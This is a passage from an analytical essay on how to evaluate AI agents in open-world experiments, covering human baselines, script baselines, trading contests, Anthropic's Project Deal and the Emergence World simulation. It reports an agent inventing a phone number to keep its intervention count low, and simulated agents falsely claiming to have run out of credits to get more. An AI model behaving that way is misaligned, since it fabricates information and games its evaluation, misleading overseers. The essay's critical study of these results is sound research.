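Lin and colleagues tried to match the hours by counting only the first ten of the 16 hours that each ARTEMIS configuration ran, but two imbalances remained. The top-scoring professional had done considerable preparatory work before receiving the virtual machine, so that person's lead over the agent is hard to interpret. ARTEMIS could also work on several targets at once, with up to eight sub-agents and 2.82 on average, so ten hours of running time may have contained close to 28 hours of sub-agent work. This is fair for a free baseline, because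 working in parallel is an ordinary advantage of software, but the result does not show that the agent accomplished more per hour of effort.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. A comparison between people and agents can still be valid if the staff treated both alike, but it is weak evidence of how either would have done against defenders trying to keep them out.

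A hurried reader is most likely to misread the cost comparison. The paper's abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second and that certain variants cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 variant came seventh, and the one that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither agent figure includes the cost of the team member who watched every session or of the time needed to check false reports, which made up two of the mixture's 11 submissions and five of GPT-5's. A company would have to add those costs to the API bill, and add recruitment, benefits and supervision to the salary.

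### When the baseline is someone's finished work

When a task would take people months, experimenters may compare the agent's result with work that people have already done. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, $3,000 of API credit, computing time and access to the web. It had 120 hours, which the experimenters later extended by 24. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the agent's versions on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

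This design sets a human standard without a human operator. It supports the claim that the agents did not produce publishable answers in six days, but not that a person would have done better in that time. The original authors had worked for months, and perhaps nobody could have answered either question in a week.

Some evidence suggests that lack of time was not the main cause of the failure. Both runs ended with more than half the API budget unspent. In one of them, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues also describe agents that dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak experiments and did not return to them. Another month might not have helped agents that used their first week this way. Still, we would need a human baseline with the same deadline to know how much of the failure the deadline caused.

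The experimenters could feasibly run this comparison by giving the same questions, API credit and six days to researchers who know the field but not the papers. If those researchers worked eight hours a day, they would have 48 hours against the agent's 144, so the report would have to give both figures. At an assumed $100 an hour, each researcher would cost $4,800, compared with the $3,000 API budget. The main difficulty would probably be finding qualified people who are free for a week.

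A second set of papers, written by humans in six days, would also help with bias in the grading, because graders could receive both sets without labels. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this tool may reject everything, and one of the outside tools did recommend accepting early drafts. The "reject" verdict is still convincing, but the difference between a 1 and a 2 means little.

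### What to report about the people

McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers tests with or without a human baseline. It scores how well a report describes the test, not the quality of the test. For each item, it sets a minimum and lists what a report must add for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment method and likely sources of bias |
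| Human results | Suitable summary figures | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those figures, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | How the people were motivated, time actually spent, and any problems |
| Reason for having no baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as an estimated cost |
| Replacement for a baseline | Another way to interpret the result | Why it is valid and what remains uncertain |

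The human run in Vending-Bench meets some of these requirements. Backlund and Petersson give the number of people, the hours and the interface, and they warn readers about the single sample. Their account of the run does not describe the participant's occupation, recruitment or pay, so it's hard to tell what sort of person the $844 represents. Lin and colleagues cover most of the requirements.

AI companies have been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared only in some places and a few were missing from all three.

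McCaslin and colleagues wrote these items for benchmarks, which don't involve physical work such as restocking a fridge. So a report on an open-world experiment should also state how many attempts each operator made, what help each received, the full cost of each, and what the counterparties knew.

### Whether a human run is worth its cost

Even specialists rarely run long human baselines. METR describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time they take people. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The previous version had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as the set grew. An eight-week shop would be much harder to staff than these software tasks, which one person can do at a computer.

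Measured times also omit some of the data a shop experiment needs. METR's earlier paper used 286 successful human attempts out of about 460, excluding failures, attempts on tasks outside the chosen set and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI use. Excluding failures can be reasonable when measuring how long a task takes someone who can do it. But if the group left out the shopkeepers who went bankrupt, it would be comparing all of the agent's runs with only the successful human runs.

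The usual objection to a human baseline is its cost. Kulveit and colleagues concede that tests involving people are slower and more expensive, since researchers must obtain ethical approval and recruit and coordinate participants. They suggest sharing infrastructure and reserving the most realistic tests for systems that are close to deployment. They are defending tests of human–AI teams, but the same approach would work for human operators, who would not have to be hired again for every new version of a prompt.

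A human operator may also cost less than Lin and colleagues' study suggests. They paid their ten professionals $20,000, about 16 times what the two ARTEMIS runs cost, but a shop with a few shelves might need only an hour of a person's attention per working day. Over eight weeks, at $30 an hour, that comes to $1,200 per operator, close to the $1,000 that the iPhone app experiment cost. The shop is scarcer than the money, because each human run occupies it for another eight weeks. A human result may not be a fair baseline for an agent tested two years later, when prices and customers have changed.

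A quicker option is to test decisions separately. The group could take forty decisions from the agent's log, including the order for 300 sandwiches, and ask ten people what they would have done with the same information. This would take an afternoon and show which of the agent's mistakes most people avoid. It wouldn't show what a person would have earned, because someone who made different choices in the first week would have faced different problems in the fifth.

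The other objection is that a claim about capability doesn't need a human baseline. This is correct if the claim is only that an agent can get an app into the App Store, and requiring a human operator in every such study would waste money.

The objection fails once someone describes the result as good, poor or comparable to a professional's. A $600 profit might be impressive in a lobby where experienced shopkeepers lose money, and disappointing in one where they make $2,000. McCaslin and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where a reader can't tell from a score of 60% how worried to be. They accept a report without a human baseline if it explains the omission and offers another reference point, such as thresholds that experts set through a structured process. But expert expectations can be wrong. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents, nine of 11 collaborators predicted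 that the agents would get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed nearly all the engineering without help. For a shop, past sales at the same site would probably be a better substitute than anyone's guess about what a person would earn.

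## Measure what would have happened without the agent

Past sales show what a site earned before any agent arrived. If the lobby has no past sales, the group can still estimate, without hiring an operator, what the shop would earn if the agent weren't there. Three reference conditions are cheap enough for most experiments.

In the no-agent condition, the group fills the shelves once, puts up a price list and a card reader, and waits eight weeks. Any profit must come from the location, the opening stock and the customers, so this condition tests whether the money would have come in anyway. For a charity fundraiser such as AI Village's, the equivalent would be a donation page that no agent promotes.

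A fixed-rule script sets every price at 40% above cost and reorders whatever has sold. If it earns about as much as the agent, the shop could have made that money by keeping its shelves full, without a language model's judgement.

The group can also test whether the helpers earned the money by having the script make the decisions instead of the agent, while the helpers step in under the same rule.

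### A 40% markup and automatic reordering

Suppose the opening stock costs $375. At a 40% markup, each dollar of stock brings in $1.40, so the profit is 0.4 times the cost of the goods sold. If the group counts unsold stock at cost, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Cost of goods sold | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock only | $375 | $525 | $150 |
| Script without help | $1,175 | $1,645 | $470 |
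| Script with help | $1,300 | $1,820 | $520 |
| Agent with help | $1,250 | $1,850 | $600 |

The opening stock sells out in the third week. The script keeps the shelves full for all eight weeks and makes $470, or 78% of the agent's profit. It makes $520 when a member of the group helps by restarting the jammed card reader and following up on a missing delivery.

The agent had help too, so the fair comparison is between its $600 and the script's $520. Its decisions added $80, about 13% of its profit. The $80 is a net figure, so the agent may have gained $200 by stocking up on cold drinks for Mondays and lost $120 on discounts.

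One run of each version could not establish a difference of $80. The group could alternate between them every week and value the stock at each handover, though the script would sometimes start with stock the agent had chosen badly. The group should also choose the script's markup before it sees any results. If it tried 10%, 40% and 80% and published only the script's worst result, almost any agent would look good.

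Researchers have to run the script in a real shop because nobody knows what customers would have bought at other prices. But in a large financial market, an account of a few thousand dollars hardly moves prices, so researchers can calculate afterwards what a simple rule would have earned. They therefore have little excuse for leaving this baseline out of trading experiments.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes this first season of its contest, Alpha Arena. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, had the same scaffold and instructions. Every two or three minutes, each received market data and the state of its account, and could open, hold or close positions in six cryptocurrencies.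 They traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a rise or fall in a coin's price. These contracts also allow leverage, which means taking a position several times larger than the money in the account.

The season lasted about 17 days, until 3 November, and each model had one run. Qwen finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489, according to the founder's figures in ForkLog (2025). The other four lost money. ChatGPT lost the most, 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

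An untouched account would still have held $10,000, so the no-agent condition doesn't need a separate run. Four of the six models finished with less. Bitcoin ended the season within a few percent of its starting price, so someone who held it would have roughly broken even. Qwen beat both baselines by about 20 percentage points, and DeepSeek beat them by a small margin.

This is weak evidence that Qwen can trade. If each model had an independent 50% chance of finishing ahead, two or fewer would do so in 34% of seasons. Qwen also pulled ahead only at the very end, so another model might have won if the season had closed earlier. Nof1 made no strong claim about skill and warned during the season that the sample was small, the period was short, and rankings had varied between runs.

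### How market direction can look like skill

A short contest between three traders with no skill can produce a clear ranking that depends only on which way the market moves. One trader always bets on a rise with 5x leverage, the second stays in cash, and the third always bets on a fall with 5x leverage. If the market rises by 3%, the first gains 15%, the second breaks even and the third loses 15%, before fees. If it falls by 3%, the first and third swap results.

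The models in Alpha Arena had leanings of this kind. Nof1 found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet on falling prices much more often than the others, that Claude rarely did, and that Qwen took the largest positions. Claude and the three models that often bet on falls all lost money, so direction alone can't explain the final ranking. Trading costs may explain part of it. In early trials, fees consumed many small gains until Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades.

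Nof1 also published one of Claude's trades in detail. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per coin, a position of about $67,000. Less than 16 hours later, bitcoin was up 2.6% and the account was up 20%. The bitcoin position accounted for $1,756 of the account's $2,037 gain.

During those hours, the scaffold called Claude 443 times, and Claude kept the position every time. An automatic order then sold the bitcoin at the target price Claude had set when buying. A script that placed the same purchase with the same exit prices would have made the same profit without any of those calls. If bitcoin had fallen by 1.5%, to Claude's other exit price, the position would have lost about $1,030. Any skill was in choosing when and how much to buy, and one trade isn't enough to tell that skill from luck.

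A better reference account would match the agent's market exposure. Whenever the agent held $30,000 of bitcoin, the reference would hold $30,000 spread over all six coins. The difference between the accounts would come from the choice of coins. If the reference instead held the agent's average exposure throughout, the difference would also include the effect of the agent's timing.

### Later seasons and other live tests

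Nof1 moved to US technology stocks for its next season, which ended in December 2025. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes eight models that traded in four contests over two weeks, starting each contest with $10,000. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

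Grok's four wins are better evidence than one, but they are not independent because the contests ran during the same two weeks. Although the instructions differed, a trading tendency that suited the market at that time could have helped Grok in all of them.

Business Standard also cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 market contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in each contest, luck alone would usually produce at least one profitable model.

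Other live tests have run longer. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covered stocks and prediction markets for 50 days and reports that strong performance in one market did not carry over to another. Luck or market direction may have produced much of the success, though different markets may also require different skills.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) compares its agents with buying and holding. Over two months, one agent that traded Tesla shares beat holding them, with a Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies) of 6.47. Another agent reached 2.45 on bitcoin. If these are annual figures, as is usual, two months of daily returns leave a margin of error of about 5 either way, so the bitcoin result could easily be luck. The Tesla result is hard to dismiss as chance on its own, but it is a highlight from several agents and assets.

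### Fixed rules in a replayed market

Replaying past prices allows far more runs than a live contest. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in three periods of the US stock market, with 91 runs in all. The agents saw each headline only after its publication time. The paper compared them with five textbook trading rules, applied to the same 56 stocks at the same costs. The table gives total returns, and the models' averages come from runs that hid company names and dates.

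| | 2026, rising | 2022, falling | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 index | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Four other rules | −6.5% to +4.9% | −16.3% to −4.2% | +2.2% to +27.6% |
| Six models | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

In 2022 every model lost less than the index fund on average, but the agents had only 44% of their money in shares that year. Anyone who keeps half their money in cash loses about half as much in a falling market, so the smaller losses alone don't show skill. The same caution left the agents behind the index in 2026.

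Wang emphasises that trend following made more money than every agent. This is true of 2020 and 2026, but in 2022 five of the six models beat that rule. In 2026 four models beat every rule except trend following, and all six beat the breakout rule. An experimenter who had used only the breakout rule could have announced that language models can trade. Experimenters should name several rules in advance and report them all.

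To separate market exposure from the choice of shares, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to an equation of this kind:

agent's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + style terms + error

Here β measures how strongly the account moved with the market. The style terms cover leanings towards small companies, growth companies and recent winners, and α is the remaining return. No run had a statistically significant α, but a year of returns is a short sample, and a typical run would have needed an α of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average α over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves little room for skill at picking shares.

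Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The decisions of an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the actual decisions ranked at the 54th. Experimenters could easily apply this check to a live contest, since it requires only the log of trades and public prices.

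The repeated runs also show how little we can learn about individual models from a contest such as Alpha Arena. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026.

### Human help in CRUX #1

Alpha Arena allowed no help during the season, but many open-world experiments allow it. In CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues measured success mainly by whether the iPhone app was published, and secondarily by the number of interventions. The agent couldn't have published the app alone, because Apple's rules required human approval before release, and the five interventions would have produced no app without the agent. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each intervention than to split the credit into percentages, which can't be done sensibly when both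 were necessary.

| Intervention | How Kapoor and colleagues classed it | Likely course without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two involving sign-in dialogs that reject automated clicks | Apple's rules | The agent stops at the dialog |
| Approval before release | Apple's rules | The app stays unpublished, or the agent breaks the rules |
| Restart after the scaffold, OpenClaw, crashed | Infrastructure | The agent stops until someone restarts it |
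| Suggestion to reuse login credentials | The agent's own failure | The agent may lose track of the review |

The last column is an inference from their account. The credentials failure may have mattered less than it seems, because the agent had already submitted the app and the failure interrupted its monitoring. Apple might have approved the app anyway. After the suggestion, the agent found another key it could use and never completed the login.

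Kapoor and colleagues admit that excusing the crash was a judgement call. But they left OpenClaw's settings almost unchanged so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and a typical user would have to deal with crashes too. For a claim about that user's experience, the crash should therefore count as an avoidable intervention, which raises the total from one to two.

The classification matters even more for their warning that agents could flood the App Store with spam. A spammer would also have to deal with Apple's dialogs, so it makes sense to excuse them when judging the agent but not when estimating the spammer's work. If each intervention takes two minutes, 1,000 apps would require about 167 hours of human work if all five interventions recur with every app, and about 33 hours if only one does. Kapoor and colleagues note that the initial setup, which took about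 eight person-hours and $50 in API costs, is needed only once.

An agent can also keep its intervention count low by behaving badly. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, when asking the team for one would have been better behaviour but would have raised the count. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on unnecessary requests for help, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that knowing about the evaluation may have led it to make up the number. Experimenters should therefore also report errors that nobody corrected.

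The agent checked Apple's review queue every five minutes, which accounted for about $975 of the run's roughly $1,000 cost. A short script could have made those checks and woken the agent when the status changed. The remaining $25 is a better guide to the cost of building and submitting the app.

### A template for an intervention log

A useful log records when each intervention happened, what triggered it, who acted and what the run would have done otherwise. For the shop, it might look like this:

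| Time | Trigger | Who acted, and how | What the run would have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2, Tuesday 10:15 | The card reader jammed | A student restarted it in five minutes | Lost about $30 in profit before the next restocking |
| Week 3, Monday 9:40 | The agent ordered 300 sandwiches with a shelf life of two days | A researcher cancelled the order in two minutes | Sold about 40, thrown away 260 and lost about $610 |
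| Week 6, Thursday 14:00 | The agent asked whether to refund a customer | A researcher told it to apply the refund policy | Unclear; at most a $12 refund |

The last column is always an estimate. Whoever steps in should write it immediately, before they know how the run will end, and give a range if they are unsure. The group should log its setup work and dry runs separately, because fixing a fault the day before the start takes as much human effort as fixing it the day after.

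If nobody had cancelled the order for 300 sandwiches, the agent would have lost $10 instead of making $600. The script would still have made $520, because it reorders only what has sold. The agent's $80 lead over the script therefore depends on someone checking its orders, and without that check it would have trailed by $530.

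## Compare models in the same live setting

Comparing the agent with a fixed-markup script can show how much the agent's decisions added to the shop's profit, but not whether another model would have decided better. To find that out, the group has to run both models, and it can arrange the runs in three ways.

An experiment can randomly assign the models to people within one setting. When a customer first writes to the shop, the software picks the old or the new model for that customer for all eight weeks. Both models then deal with the same shelves and the same canteen next door, and only chance determines which model gets the difficult customers. The result shows how much more the shop earns from a customer when the new model serves them and the old model serves the others.

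The group can also give each model its own copies of the setting, for example by dividing the shops in twenty buildings among the models. This shows what happens when one model runs a whole shop, including effects that build up slowly, like a reputation for giving discounts. This design is expensive because each building counts as one observation, however many customers its shop has.

Running the models in one shared space, like the two competing shops in one lobby, takes the fewest resources. Because the shops interfere with each other, the result shows only which one earns more against that particular rival.

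### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. Each person had a $100 budget, which they later received as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

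The agents then advertised items and haggled over them on Slack in ordinary English. Software gave them turns at random, and no person approved a deal or gave advice along the way. Anthropic ran the whole market four times at once, with the same people:

| Market | Model for each agent | Visible to participants during the week | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
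| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. According to the blogger dgallitelli's summary of the technical appendix, Anthropic drew the models for B and C separately, so the same person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey about the results. This mainly protected their survey answers from bias, since they could not influence the trading.

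Anthropic could run the same week four times, which most open-world experiments can't do, because both sides of every deal were software agents. Four agents can each sell the same snowboard as long as only one of the sales has to go through. The disadvantage is that the comparison between Opus and Haiku comes entirely from deals that nobody carried out. This should not have changed how the agents haggled if they had the same instructions in every market.

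In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. This is good evidence that agents can run a small market among colleagues, but every agent used Opus, so market A doesn't compare models.

### What Opus users gained

Participants brought different things to sell. Someone with a popular bicycle will make more deals than someone with a bag of ping-pong balls, whichever model they get. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with 69 people one model could still get more of the popular items.

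Anthropic dealt with this by using person fixed effects, which compare each participant with themselves. Suppose Ana makes eight deals with Opus in market B and five with Haiku in market C, while Ben makes three with Haiku in B and four with Opus in C. Ana's difference is three deals and Ben's is one, so Opus is worth two deals on average. Ana's better belongings do not affect the result because she had them in both markets. As an equation:

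deals = the person's own level + δ × (1 with Opus, 0 with Haiku) + error

Here δ is the advantage of having Opus. People who had the same model in both markets provide no information about δ, so the estimate comes from roughly half of the participants.

Item fixed effects apply the same idea to goods. They compare the price of a bicycle with the price of the same bicycle in another market, so a model gets no credit for happening to sell expensive things. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice contribute to the comparison.

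The table gives Anthropic's estimates. The ranges in the last column are approximate and come from the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 |
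| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 | −0.27 to +0.70 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

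The effect on item sales is not statistically significant, but Opus may still have helped items sell, since the range runs from almost zero to 13 percentage points and is mostly positive. The extra deals per person include purchases as well as sales, so Opus may also have helped people find things to buy.

All of these ranges are probably too narrow. The calculations account for similarities among one person's deals, but they mostly treat different people's results as independent. People's results in a market affect each other, because when one agent buys the only bicycle, nobody else can. The comparison also comes from two mixed markets, and dgallitelli points out that Anthropic neither preregistered its analysis nor released the data.

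Anthropic warns that its price estimates may reflect more than bargaining skill, because it assigned models at random but let the agents choose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the extra $2.68 came from finding them and not from bargaining. An Opus user gets the money either way, but showing that Opus is a tougher negotiator would require assigning the pairs at random too.

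### The $5.55 price gap

In the report, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The adjusted figure for what a buyer saves by having Opus is $2.45, less than half that difference.

The full set of averages, which dgallitelli takes from the appendix, helps explain the discrepancy. The last two columns compare each pairing with deals between two Haiku agents, first using the raw averages and then using Anthropic's adjusted effects.

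| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$4.49 | +$2.68 |
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | −$1.06 | +$0.23 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | −$0.85 | −$2.45 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | $0 | $0 |

The gap may exist because the pairings traded different items. If just six of the 93 deals between Opus sellers and Haiku buyers had been for $100 items instead of $15 ones, the average would rise by $5.48, almost the whole gap. We can't rule this out from the raw averages, but the adjusted figures compare each item with itself.

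The other explanation is that the two models interact. Perhaps a weak buyer overpays mainly against a strong seller, because a weak seller doesn't press its advantage. The raw averages fit this explanation. Replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer adds $5.55 to the price when the seller is Opus, but only $0.85 when the seller is Haiku.

Anthropic's adjusted estimates can't confirm or reject an interaction, because they come from an equation that has only one buyer effect:

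price = item's level + market's level + 2.68 × (Opus seller) − 2.45 × (Opus buyer) + error

If an Opus buyer really saved $4.00 against an Opus seller and $0.90 against a Haiku seller, this equation could give a saving of about $2.45, because it averages the two. Testing for this interaction would require another term for deals in which both agents are Opus. In a balanced design, that term has about twice the margin of error of the separate effects, so an interaction of $4 might not be detectable in these data.

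Both explanations may be partly true. Until someone publishes the extra term, $2.45 is the better estimate of what a weaker model costs a buyer for the same item. The averages don't fully support dgallitelli's claim, based on the 30% difference in raw prices, that the capability gap "was being exploited".

### What would happen if everyone had Opus

The experiment measured the advantage of having Opus in a market where about half of the other agents were Haiku. Because of interference between agents, it doesn't support the prediction that giving every employee Opus would get each former Haiku user two more deals and better prices.

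The price advantage would mostly disappear if everyone had Opus. An Opus seller gets $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer pays $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, so the price is only $0.23 higher when both have Opus than when both have Haiku. Upgrading everyone can't improve prices for both buyers and sellers, because raising the price helps sellers but hurts buyers.

Extra deals are different, since they may leave both sides better off. Some of the 2.07 could be deals that Opus agents took from slower Haiku agents, and these would vanish in a market with only Opus. But Opus may also have found matches that nobody would otherwise have made, and those would remain.

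Markets A and D could help here because everyone in them had Opus. The four pairings in dgallitelli's table add up to 364 deals. If they cover every deal in the two mixed markets, the two Opus markets produced the other 418 of the experiment's 782 deals. Each deal involves two people, so the average participant made 6.1 deals in an Opus market and 5.3 in a mixed one, a difference of 0.8. If upgrading simply gave each Haiku user another 2.07 deals, the difference would have been about 1.0.

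The numbers are close enough that many of the extra deals seem to have been new ones, but the increase could easily be chance. The average Opus market and the average mixed one differed by 27 deals. Markets A and D differed by 46, with 186 and 232 deals, although the only difference in their setup was whether participants could watch.

A better test would set the share of Opus agents at 0% in some markets, 50% in others and 100% in the rest. Anthropic ran only two markets at 50%, two at 100%, and none at 0%, where every agent would be Haiku. If the 46-deal gap is typical of identical markets, a study would need about 23 markets at each level for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 27 deals. This estimate is very rough because it relies on two markets to judge how much markets vary. Extra markets among agents would still be much cheaper than extra shops, because nobody has to deliver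 anything.

### Did people notice the weaker model?

Anthropic also concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. In the survey, 61 participants ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result (p = 0.345). Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals.

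The disadvantage was not obvious to most people, but the survey was too small to show that they couldn't detect it. Even if 65% of all users would prefer their Opus results, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. The satisfaction ratings are consistent with a difference of up to 0.7 points on the seven-point scale.

Averaging the fairness ratings may also hide some unfairness. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for a lamp and sold a bicycle too cheaply might give ratings that average 4, the score for a fair deal. Asking participants how much each deal had favoured them would avoid this.

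Anthropic also found no significant effect from telling an agent to negotiate aggressively, and says that model quality mattered much more than instructions. However, agents with aggressive instructions were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item (p = 0.43), which is close to the 6.6 points for Opus, though the estimate for instructions is much less precise.

Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression set asking prices about $26 higher. Anthropic tried to adjust for this, but they may have differed from other participants in other ways. A fair comparison would have assigned the negotiating style at random, as Anthropic did with the model. Anthropic could have done this in the same four markets, but it would have had to ignore what some volunteers had asked for.

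### A separate world for each model

A market that mixes models can't show how a community develops when all its members run on the same model. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving each model its own copy of a simulated town. The agents receive real weather and news and have limited internet access. They need energy to stay alive, and they can pass laws with 70% of the vote.

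Each of the five copies had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four used a single model throughout, and one mixed all four models. Akkil and colleagues kept the following the same:

- more than 40 locations, with the same weather and news schedules
- the agents' roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator
- the rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson
- starting resources, empty memories and neutral relationships
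- a catalogue of more than 120 tools

The towns ended up very differently:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for 15 days | Moderate activity with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rapid violence and arson | A few proposals |
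| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, mostly early | The most votes, with approval near 55% |

Each town should count as one observation of a model, rather than ten, because its ten agents talk, trade and attack each other. One early fire can change the behaviour of all ten. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each version "several times" and saw the same general course every time, but they don't say how many, and their figures come from one representative run of each.

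How much we can conclude depends on how many towns each model ran. Suppose two models each run three towns, and all three of one model's towns outlast all three of the other's. If the models were equivalent, a given model would achieve this by chance once in 20 experiments. With two towns each it would happen once in six, and with four towns each once in 70. Publishing the number of survivors in every run would have taken almost no effort.

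If the pattern did repeat in three or four runs, the contrast between Claude's town and Grok's is hard to explain without the model. Smaller differences are less reliable. The mixed town added 15 articles to its constitution and Gemini's added 12, but another run might reverse that order. The ranking also depends on what one counts, because Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have run out of credits and asked for more while its account still held some.

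Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about model rankings. They chose cheaper models, so the results may not apply to each company's best. They are less cautious in defining their crime measure, where they write that a high count under identical rules is attributable to the model. This ignores the possibility that a bad first day led to one town's high count.

The mixed town provides a direct example of interference. This table shows what share of each model's actions were crimes, in its own town and among the others:

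| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's change is the most striking. The Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten crimes, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in Grok's own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours may have restrained them. But the rate in Grok's own town comes from its four violent days, and the paper reports only one mixed town.

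The evidence that Claude behaved worse alongside other models is much weaker. It consists of three crimes, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions. Agents on the same model could also behave differently. Crimes made up 7.8% of one Gemini agent's actions in the mixed town, 3.1% of another's and 0.6% of a third's. An experimenter who had included only one Gemini agent could have called the model dangerous or fairly harmless, depending on which agent it was.

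Copying a real setting is harder than copying a simulated one. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a station each. All four began with the same prompt and $20, and had to choose the music, plan the programmes, deal with listeners and find sponsors. The Decoder emphasises how different the models' personalities became.

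With only one station per model, we can't know whether the same personalities would appear again. Andon Labs could have learned a lot by adding a second Claude station. If it had sounded as different from the first as Grok's did, the model would be a poor explanation for the differences. The four stations may also have affected each other, since anyone could listen to all of them and a sponsor might want only one.

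### Shared spaces

The agents in AI Village affect each other constantly. Each has its own computer, but they share a group chat and usually work on the same goal. AI Village's review of its first nine months reports that 19 models pursued 16 goals.

AI Village's clearest figures on newer and older agents are for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus played 15 matches in a chess tournament while Sonnet played 8, and it made 18 exhibits for a digital museum while Sonnet made 8. AI Village concludes that Opus works at nearly twice the pace. Both models had the same goal in the same period, so this is better evidence than a comparison between spring and winter.

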